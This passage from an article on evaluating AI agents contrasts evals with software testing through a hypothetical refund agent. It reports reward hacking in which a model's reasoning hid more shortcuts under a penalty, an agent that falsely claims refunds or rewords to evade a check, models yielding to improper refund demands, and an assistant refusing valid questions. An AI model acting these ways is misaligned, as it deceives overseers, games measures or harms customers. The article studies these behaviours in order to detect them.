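The logs also showed weaknesses that the scores did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference would matter to a shop choosing between these models, because real customers will also push for exceptions.

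One objection to log analysis is that it just adds another fallible grader, which somebody then has to evaluate. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task, so a model that makes a poor agent can still label transcripts well. They also expect log analysis to cost less than running more trials. Their claim that the work is easier is plausible for an explicit refusal but less so for a subtle deception, and the shop can only find out how accurate the scanner is by comparing its labels with a person's.

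### Testing for progress and guarding against regression

The shop now has two reasons to keep running its tasks. The 40 uncertain tasks can serve as an *improvement evaluation*, which measures progress on things the agent does badly and so needs tasks with room for a better score. The 60 tasks that always pass can serve as a *regression evaluation*, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, so its score should stay close to 100%.

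Husain and Shankar suggest building a test set from important workflows and confirmed failures, and running it whenever the application changes. These sets often grow to 100 examples or more, but they should stay cheap enough to run frequently. For example, once the engineers have fixed the early claims, they can turn the transcripts that exposed them into tasks that would catch the problem if it returned.

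A regression set detects a broad decline more reliably than it detects a single broken task. If the pass rate on all 60 dependable tasks fell from 100% to 98%, 300 trials would produce about six failures, and the chance of seeing none would be well under 1%. If only the kettle task's pass rate fell, to 80%, all five of its trials would pass about a third of the time. The shop should run extra trials on the few tasks where a failure would be most expensive.

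Tasks move from one purpose to the other as systems improve. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure their progress. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became saturated in about 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of the 92-point rise.

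A later model can gain at most 2.4 points on that version, however much better it is at mathematics, so measuring further progress requires harder problems. The existing problems can still show whether a cheaper or faster model has lost the ability to solve them.

### When the score improves but the agent doesn't

Engineers who keep adjusting an agent to do well on the same tasks may *overfit* it, which means fitting it to those tasks instead of to the requests the tasks represent. For example, an engineer who has read the kettle transcripts could add a line to the agent's instructions saying that cracked kettles always qualify for a refund. The agent would then pass the kettle task every time, but it would be no better at handling requests about cracked teapots.

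Overfitting can also happen when nobody writes such a line. Suppose the engineers try ten new wordings of the instructions, none of which changes the true pass rate of 80%. The standard error on these 100 tasks is 1.4 points, so the best of the ten will score about 82% on average. If the shop keeps that version and reports its score, the two-point improvement will be due entirely to luck.

The usual remedy is to split the tasks into three sets, as with the labels for an LLM judge. Engineers can read everything in the *exploratory set* and compare versions on the *tuning set* as often as they like. The *final set* stays hidden until they have chosen a version, and then they report that version's score on it.

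The shop's 100 tasks are now exploratory, because the expert has read the failures and the engineers have acted on them. The 84% could therefore be a little too high, though a single change with a prediction made in advance is less likely to mislead than the best of ten attempts. The shop has to write new tasks for the tuning and final sets. It must keep variants of one request in the same set, because a teapot task in the final set tests very little if the engineers have already tuned the agent on the kettle version. If the engineers change the agent because of a disappointing final score, that set has become a tuning set and they need a new final set.

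This protection costs money. A final set of 50 tasks with five trials each would estimate the agent's score on the wider population of requests with a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 2.8 for 100 tasks. A small team may prefer to save its final set for important decisions, such as whether to let the agent pay refunds without approval.

Hidden tasks don't help if the agent learns to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case from training at Google. Models in training sometimes earn a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, which is called *reward hacking*. In one run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

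Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the words associated with hacking would have thought the penalty was working.

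If the 26% is roughly the rise in hacking, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The model was taking more shortcuts and was harder to catch. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. This was one small run that didn't produce any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

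The shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it counts early claims by searching for "I've refunded", and an engineer tells the agent never to use that phrase. The count will drop to zero, but the agent may write "That's all taken care of" instead. The database query would still find the missing refunds, because the engineer's change didn't affect the database. For every fix, the team should have at least one measure that the fix can't change directly, and should read some of the trials that now pass.

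### Do teams need formal evaluations?

Some people who build AI products doubt that evals are worth the work, and would rather use the product every day, trust an expert's taste and run A/B tests on customers. People who use a product all day find problems that nobody would have thought to write a task for. An expert can often tell that a reply is wrong before she can state the criterion it breaks, and criteria drift suggests that she may need to see the reply before she can state it. An A/B test measures what customers actually do, while a fixed set of tasks slowly goes out of date. The sceptics can also point to Claude Code, which Anthropic first developed without formal evals.

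Shankar's reply, written with Husain on hamel.dev, removes much of the disagreement because they define evaluation broadly enough to include human review and A/B tests. At minimum, they want one expert to spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. They advise teams to begin with error analysis and build an automated check only when a failure justifies the effort. In their own projects, they spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, most of it on understanding failures. A developer who uses her product every day, writes down what goes wrong and checks that the problems stop is already doing much of what they recommend. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* also agrees with the sceptics that another automated grader won't fix a product if the team has stopped reading its outputs.

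But this reply doesn't settle whether a team should also keep its tasks and criteria fixed so it can repeat the test. The answer seems to depend mostly on whether the staff resemble the users. Programmers who build a coding agent use it themselves and can judge its work. The shop's staff aren't trying to return a worn jacket, and they never find out whether the money reached a customer's card.

A/B tests also have drawbacks. If live requests were as hard as the shop's tasks, the shop would need about 1,440 customers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 80% to 84%. About 520 customers across both versions would get the wrong result during the experiment, and someone would have to identify them. Running the 100 tasks harms nobody and shows which fault has changed, but it doesn't measure whether customers come back to the shop. OpenAI recommends using evals alongside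 A/B tests for products that outside customers use. The shop could use its tasks to reject versions that make false statements about refunds, then run an A/B test on the remaining versions.

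## How evaluations differ from software testing

One remedy for the agent's misreadings of the refund policy was to let code work out the return deadline. Suppose the shop writes a *function*, a piece of code that does one job. It takes the price the customer paid and the number of days since delivery, and returns the amount to refund. Its *specification*, the written description of what it should do, is a single rule: refund the full price up to and including day 30, and nothing after that. The rule and the shop's other numbers are illustrative.

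A *unit test* checks one small piece of code by itself. A programmer runs the function with a price of $64 and 11 days, and the test passes if the function returns $64. A second test uses 31 days and passes if the function returns $0. Programmers usually rerun such tests after every change. A test used this way is a *regression test*, and it has the same purpose as the regression evaluation of the agent.

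Every test needs a *test oracle*. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2020) define this in their joint guidelines on testing AI-based systems as a "source of information for determining whether a test has passed or failed". The function's oracle is its specification. The guidelines also count a similar program or a human expert as an oracle, so the refund expert who labels the agent's transcripts is one.

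Oracles can be wrong even for simple code. Some tools write regression tests by running a program and recording its output. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that this assumes the program is correct. Suppose the programmer had written "fewer than 30 days" by mistake. The tool would record $0 as the right refund for day 30, and the test would fail once someone fixed the bug. Language models can make the same mistake. In an experiment the paper cites, the share of faults that tests detected fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote the tests from faulty code.

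### The refund function beside the refund agent

| | Unit test of the function | Evaluation of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What "correct" means | One amount for each input | Any conversation that meets the three criteria |
| Who decides it | Whoever wrote the specification | The refund expert, who may revise the criteria after reading transcripts |
| What one failure shows | The function or the test is wrong | The agent can fail this task, but not how often it does |
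| Where the fault may be | A few lines of code | The instructions, policy text, tools, harness, model, task or grader |
| What coverage means | How much of the code the tests ran | How well the tasks represent customers' requests |
| What can change without a change to the shop's code | Very little | The model, the company that hosts it and the customers |

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued". The same request can have many acceptable answers, and an answer that suits a product manager may not suit a technical lead. Many different replies to the kettle customer could be acceptable, but the refund has to be $64. The evaluation therefore combines one check as exact as a unit test with others that need more judgement.

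Evaluations and software tests also differ in when people decide what is correct. In *test-driven development*, programmers write a test before the code that must pass it. Airbnb's engineers follow what they call the equivalent for generative AI. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, advises teams to set release conditions at the start, but to discover most failures by reading outputs instead of trying to predict them all. Like Husain and Shankar, the engineers would give one named person the final say on what counts as correct.

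In a simplified example of an assistant that answers questions about travel policies, a team reads 100 outputs. In 15 of them, the assistant has made up policy details. Another eight are correct but too long, five refuse valid questions, and three have a broken data format. An ordinary software test could have caught the broken format before anyone read the outputs. To catch the invented details, which are the most common problem, the team needs a grader that can compare an answer with the source documents.

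Faults are easier to find in the function than in an agent. If the function returns $0 on day 30, the failed test shows the function, the input and the wrong result, and the programmer has only a few lines to read. She changes "fewer than 30" to "30 or fewer", and the test passes from then on. Huo and colleagues note that a conventional program may stop with an error where it fails, whereas an agent can carry on after an early mistake whose effects appear many steps later.

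Even when the shop knows which step went wrong, it may not know what to change. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists several possible repairs outside the model, such as better instructions or a filter on its output. But if the cause lies in the model's billions of learned numbers, a real repair may require more training. A repair can also have side effects. Correcting the deadline in the function changes the refund only on day 30, but adding a sentence to the agent's instructions could affect any conversation, so the shop has to rerun all 100 tasks.

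Programmers measure *coverage* to find code that their tests have missed. *Branch coverage* is the share of a program's forks that the tests have followed in each direction. The refund function has one fork, at the deadline, and the tests for days 11 and 31 follow it both ways, so their branch coverage is 100%. But they would miss the "fewer than 30" mistake. A stricter measure, the *mutation score*, would expose this gap. To calculate it, a tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "30 or fewer" with "fewer than 30", and counts how many cause a test to fail. Only a test on day 30 would catch that change.

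These measures are much less useful for the agent. A conversation about a cracked kettle may run nearly every line of the harness, but it provides no evidence about how the agent handles a request about opened headphones, because both requests run the same code. ISO/IEC describe one attempt to adapt the idea, called *neuron coverage*, the share of a neural network's units that become active during a set of tests. The shop can't see these units if it rents its model from another company. Even if it could, the tests might activate most of them without including a single dishonest customer.

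Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted measure of whether an agent's tests are sufficient. They suggest counting the tools, sequences of steps and kinds of request that the tests cover. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with security, speed, resilience and similar requirements, an imbalance that counting the lines of code run by the tests would not have revealed.

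### Why every test cannot have to pass

Software teams commonly refuse to release a new version until every regression test passes, or is "green". This works for the refund function because correct code passes every time. But the shop's agent passes 40 of its 100 tasks only half the time. If the shop runs each task once, all 100 will pass with probability

0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion

At one run a minute, the shop would wait about two million years on average for a release.

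Programmers sometimes rerun a failed test and accept the release if it then passes. Doing this with the agent would make an impossible standard achievable but meaningless. If the shop allowed up to ten attempts per task and required only one success, an uncertain task would fail all ten only once in 1,024 times. All 100 tasks would pass in about 96% of runs, although the agent would still fail 20% of first attempts.

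The shop therefore needs a *release gate* based on a rate. OpenAI's example evals have targets like this, such as positive ratings for at least 70% of answers. The shop can't set the gate at the agent's true pass rate of 80%, because an unchanged agent would fall below that in nearly half of all runs. Even if the shop sets the gate at 78%, or 390 passes in 500 trials, it will reject the unchanged agent about 7% of the time. A team that made 30 harmless changes a year would have about two rejected by chance.

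To choose a better gate, the shop has to decide how often it is willing to reject an agent that hasn't got worse, and what size of decline it most wants to catch. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance of a false rejection. An unchanged agent gets 400 passes on average, with a standard error of about 7, so the gate has to be about 2.3 standard errors below that average, at 384 passes. The shop then checks how often an agent that has got worse would get through. The table uses an agent that passes the uncertain tasks only 40% of the time, which lowers its overall pass rate to 76%.

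| Trials | Passes required | Unchanged 80% agent rejected | Worse 76% agent accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 390 (78.0%) | 7% | 9% |
| 500 | 384 (76.8%) | 1% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 777 (77.7%) | 1% | 5% |

With 500 trials, the shop can reduce false rejections only by accepting more bad versions. With 1,000, it can keep false rejections at 1% and catch most declines of this size. If the extra trials cost too much, the shop has to decide which mistake is less harmful. A false rejection may delay a release by a day, while a worse agent would fail four more of every hundred requests like those in the test.

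These calculations assume that the shop knows the true pass rate and that nothing else has changed, such as the load on the model's servers. The shop would be safer running the current and new versions side by side and setting the gate on the difference between their scores. But the current version's score would then vary too, so with 500 trials of each version, the shop would have to tolerate a drop of nearly 5 points to keep false rejections at 1%.

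The shop should compare each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the latest release. Otherwise the agent could lose two points with every release, and each loss would usually pass the gate.

### Failures that should block a release at once

Some failures are too serious to judge by the average pass rate. Suppose the agent refunds a stranger's card in one of the 500 trials. The pass rate falls by only 0.2 points, but if the shop handles 3,000 similar requests a month, at that rate six refunds a month will go to the wrong person. The same reasoning applies if the agent reveals another customer's address. A single occurrence should block the release if the failure is so harmful that it would be unacceptable even at the lowest rate the test can measure.

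A person should read the transcript before the shop acts, because a grader that wrongly flags 1% of trials would raise five false alarms in every run. If the failure is real, the shop shouldn't accept the agent just because it passes a rerun, since the first trial has already shown that the agent can make the mistake.

A run without such a failure would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 18 wrong refunds a month, even if the 500 trials were independent requests. The shop can get much better protection by changing the refund tool so that it pays only the card used for the original order, whatever the agent requests. Programmers can check this rule with unit tests, which should have to pass every time.

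### Testing software when nobody knows the answer

The comparison so far has been a little misleading because the refund function is unusually easy to test. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the traditional lesson that a test compares a result with one already known to be correct. Often no such result is available. People may write a program to forecast the weather or simulate a bridge because they can't work out the answer without it.

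In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website on software testing, gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine, which must be wrong because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. The shop can use the same idea for any order. For example, it can reject a $640 refund on a $64 kettle without knowing the correct amount.

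In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, and researchers call the difficulty of obtaining one the *oracle problem*. Barr and colleagues surveyed the problem in 2015, before large language models were in wide use. According to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of later research, their survey organised the known ways of obtaining an oracle and showed how often a strong one is missing. A language model can now write an oracle for a program or serve as the oracle itself. An LLM judge is therefore a newer way to address the oracle problem, but it brings the model's errors and biases.

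Another answer is a *pseudo-oracle*, a separate version of the program whose results testers compare with those of the original. The shop's refund function could serve as one for part of the agent's work. It could calculate the refund for every live order, and staff could look into any case where the agent paid a different amount. They could check thousands of payments this way without an expert labelling them. The check would miss cases where the agent and the function made the same mistake, for example because the recorded delivery date was wrong.

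Software testers also deal with qualities that people disagree about. To find out whether a checkout page is easy to use, a company can watch people try to buy something, count how many finish and ask what confused them. Like the shop's evaluation, this kind of study needs a sample of tasks, a definition of success and judgements about behaviour that varies.

### Rewording a refund request

*Metamorphic testing* checks a program without a known answer by comparing its outputs for related inputs. The tester states how the output should change, or stay the same, after a given change to the input. For example, changing the sign of a number shouldn't change its square, so a program that gives different squares for 7 and −7 must have a fault, even if the tester doesn't know that the answer is 49. Terragni traces the method to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu.

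A useful rule for the refund agent is that rewording a request shouldn't change the amount. The shop can have the agent handle the same order twice, first with "My kettle arrived cracked eleven days ago and I'd like my money back" and then with "Kettle turned up broken, refund please". If the agent pays $64 the first time and $46 the second, at least one payment is wrong. Similarly, two identical cracked kettles should bring twice the refund of one, and adding a complaint about the weather shouldn't change the amount. The shop can use each rule to turn any past request into a test without specifying the correct refund.

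But on one of the agent's uncertain tasks, two trials with the same message get different grades half the time, so one pair of trials can't show whether the wording caused a difference. The shop should run each version several times and compare how often the agent pays each amount.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tried the method by turning 36 rules into programs and running about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. Terragni reports that the models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for some rules. People then checked 937 of the violations, and about 62% were real faults. In the others, the change had altered the meaning of the input, or both outputs were acceptable. If those 937 were typical, roughly 11% of the tests exposed a real fault. These are old models, so current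 ones may fail at very different rates. But the false alarms came largely from the ambiguity of language, so they would probably also occur in tests of newer models.

The shop has an advantage because its program can compare two dollar amounts exactly, while the researchers had to use a similarity score for many of their outputs. But rewording the inputs can still change their meaning. If a program rewords "arrived cracked" as "is cracked", the customer may seem to have broken the kettle herself, and a different refund could be right. The method also can't detect consistent mistakes, so an agent that wrongly paid $46 for every wording would pass.

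### Random failures in ordinary software

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. For example, a test may fail when a network is slow or two parts of a program finish in an unexpected order. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study in which developers spent 1.28% of their time repairing such tests.

Parry and colleagues studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together. The groups contained 13.5 tests on average, and the tests in each group failed for the same underlying reason. Failures in ordinary software tests are therefore often not independent, just as an agent's trials can fail together when they run on one overloaded server.

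The usual remedies for flaky tests work less well for a language model. AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism*, a guide for developers, explains that conventional software is usually unpredictable only where it connects to other systems. Programmers can replace those parts during a test with *test doubles*, simple stand-ins that always behave the same way, such as a fake database that returns the same order every time. The shop already uses a test copy of its order database, but if it replaced the language model with a stand-in, it would no longer be testing the agent.

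A stand-in for the model is still useful for testing the harness. The shop could write a script that always requests the same $64 refund twice, then check that the software makes only one payment. This test should pass every time, and a failure would mean the fault is in the shop's own code.

The AI Alliance also reports an earlier case from Netflix, where variation was central to the product. Adrian Cockcroft, who worked there, recalled that its testers had a similar problem with film recommendations around 2008. The catalogue kept changing and each customer saw different suggestions, so the company had to develop new testing methods. A flaky unit test usually needs repair, but differences between two customers' recommendations may be what the company wants. The shop's agent produces both wanted and unwanted variation. It should be free to word an apology in different ways, but it should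 not approve a refund on Monday and refuse the same one on Tuesday.

### Three views of the relationship

Chrome for Developers describes evals as "tests for your AI features" in the *Conclusion* to its course for web developers. It argues that web developers are prepared for AI's varied behaviour because they already have to make one page work across many browsers, devices and screen sizes that they can't control. It recommends familiar layers of testing, from quick checks by code to a final review by people.

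This comparison works well for environments that developers don't control, but less well for random variation. A page that looks wrong in one browser usually looks wrong there every time, so a developer can reproduce the fault and confirm the repair by checking once. Flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, are a closer precedent. Chrome for Developers also accepts that regression testing becomes partly subjective with AI, because developers have to judge whether the output is still good as well as whether the software still runs.

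OpenAI writes that the variability of generative AI makes traditional software testing methods "insufficient", but those methods can still be useful. In its definition, OpenAI treats evals as a kind of test, and ordinary code can answer many of its example questions, such as whether an agent passed the right order number to a tool. Variability is also only part of the reason traditional methods are insufficient. Even if a shop's agent always gave the same answer to the same message, someone would still have to judge whether the reply was misleading, and the agent might still fail when a customer used different words.

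Husain and Shankar define evaluation broadly enough that a unit test can be one method. The notes to their interview in Lenny's Newsletter, *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, list code-based evals alongside LLM judges and error analysis. The shop similarly uses a database query to check the payment and a judge to assess the reply. But under this definition, a team can say it "has evals" when it only checks the data format, which would have missed the invented policy details in Airbnb's example.

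Coding benchmarks combine the two methods. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent changes a software project and the benchmark runs the project's tests. Some tests check whether the agent fixed the reported problem, and regression tests check whether it broke anything else. An attempt succeeds only if all of these tests pass. The benchmark then reports the share of tasks solved, which nobody expects to be 100%. Requiring every test to pass suits the code the agent wrote, while a rate suits the agent because it might write different code next time. Unit tests can also be bad graders. OpenAI found that some in this benchmark required details the task never mentioned.

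*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) takes the middle position that completely discarding traditional methods is neither realistic nor necessary. The three views conflict mainly when people use them to decide what a team can leave out. A web developer who hears that evals are just tests may demand that every eval pass. A product manager who hears that traditional tests are insufficient may neglect to test the refund function, which could pay the wrong amount on day 30 however well the agent performs.

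### What the testing standards say

Standards bodies mostly treat AI testing as an extension of software testing. ISO/IEC's 2020 guidelines, TR 29119-11, identify the oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems. They cover metamorphic testing, A/B tests and comparison with a pseudo-oracle. ISO/IEC still list the first edition as current, although it came out two years before ChatGPT. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements that a company has to meet.

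A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI testing. Its overview, TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, explains how to apply the general software-testing standards, whose concepts and processes ISO/IEC (2025) considers usable for any AI system. Teams identify a system's risks and choose their tests based on them. The overview also includes specialist tests for data quality and AI models, so ISO/IEC evidently doesn't think the general methods are enough by themselves.

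The rest of the series is less settled. ISO/IEC sent the first draft of part 3, on verification and validation, back to its committee in October 2025, and a second draft entered the formal approval stage in February 2026. Part 7, on red-teaming, was still a newly registered project in April 2025. Part 8 is closest to the shop's needs because it covers generative AI systems that produce text from a written prompt. ISO/IEC list it as under development, with a working group's draft. Since its stated scope is text, it may offer little guidance on an agent that also moves money.

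### Differences of degree and of kind

Evaluations differ from software tests mostly in degree. Missing oracles, random failures, changing inputs and disagreements about quality all existed in software testing before language models. A team that tests an agent is likely to meet all of them at once, and in the core of its product rather than at the edges. The team therefore has to run more trials, read more transcripts and use release gates that allow some failures.

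If evaluations differ in kind from software tests, the difference is most likely in the reason for expecting the next case to turn out like the last. A programmer can read the refund function and see that it treats a $64 order on day 11 and a $48 order on day 12 the same way, so one passing test is good evidence about both. Nobody can read a language model like this, so a successful kettle refund is much weaker evidence that a teapot refund will succeed. The shop has to test a sample of requests and estimate how often the agent will succeed on others. For the same reason, it can't measure coverage by counting lines of code or repair a fault by correcting a line.

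Even this boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since no one person can read all the code in a large banking system or web browser. But programmers can usually trace a wrong result to specific instructions and predict what a correction will do. With a language model, they have to make the change and run the evaluation again to see what it did.

The shop can remove some of this uncertainty by moving rules such as the 30-day deadline or the restriction to the original card from the agent's instructions into code. It can then read each rule, test it exactly and require every test to pass. It can't do the same for interpreting what a customer wants when she writes "it came broken, what now?", so it needs an evaluation for that part of the agent's work.
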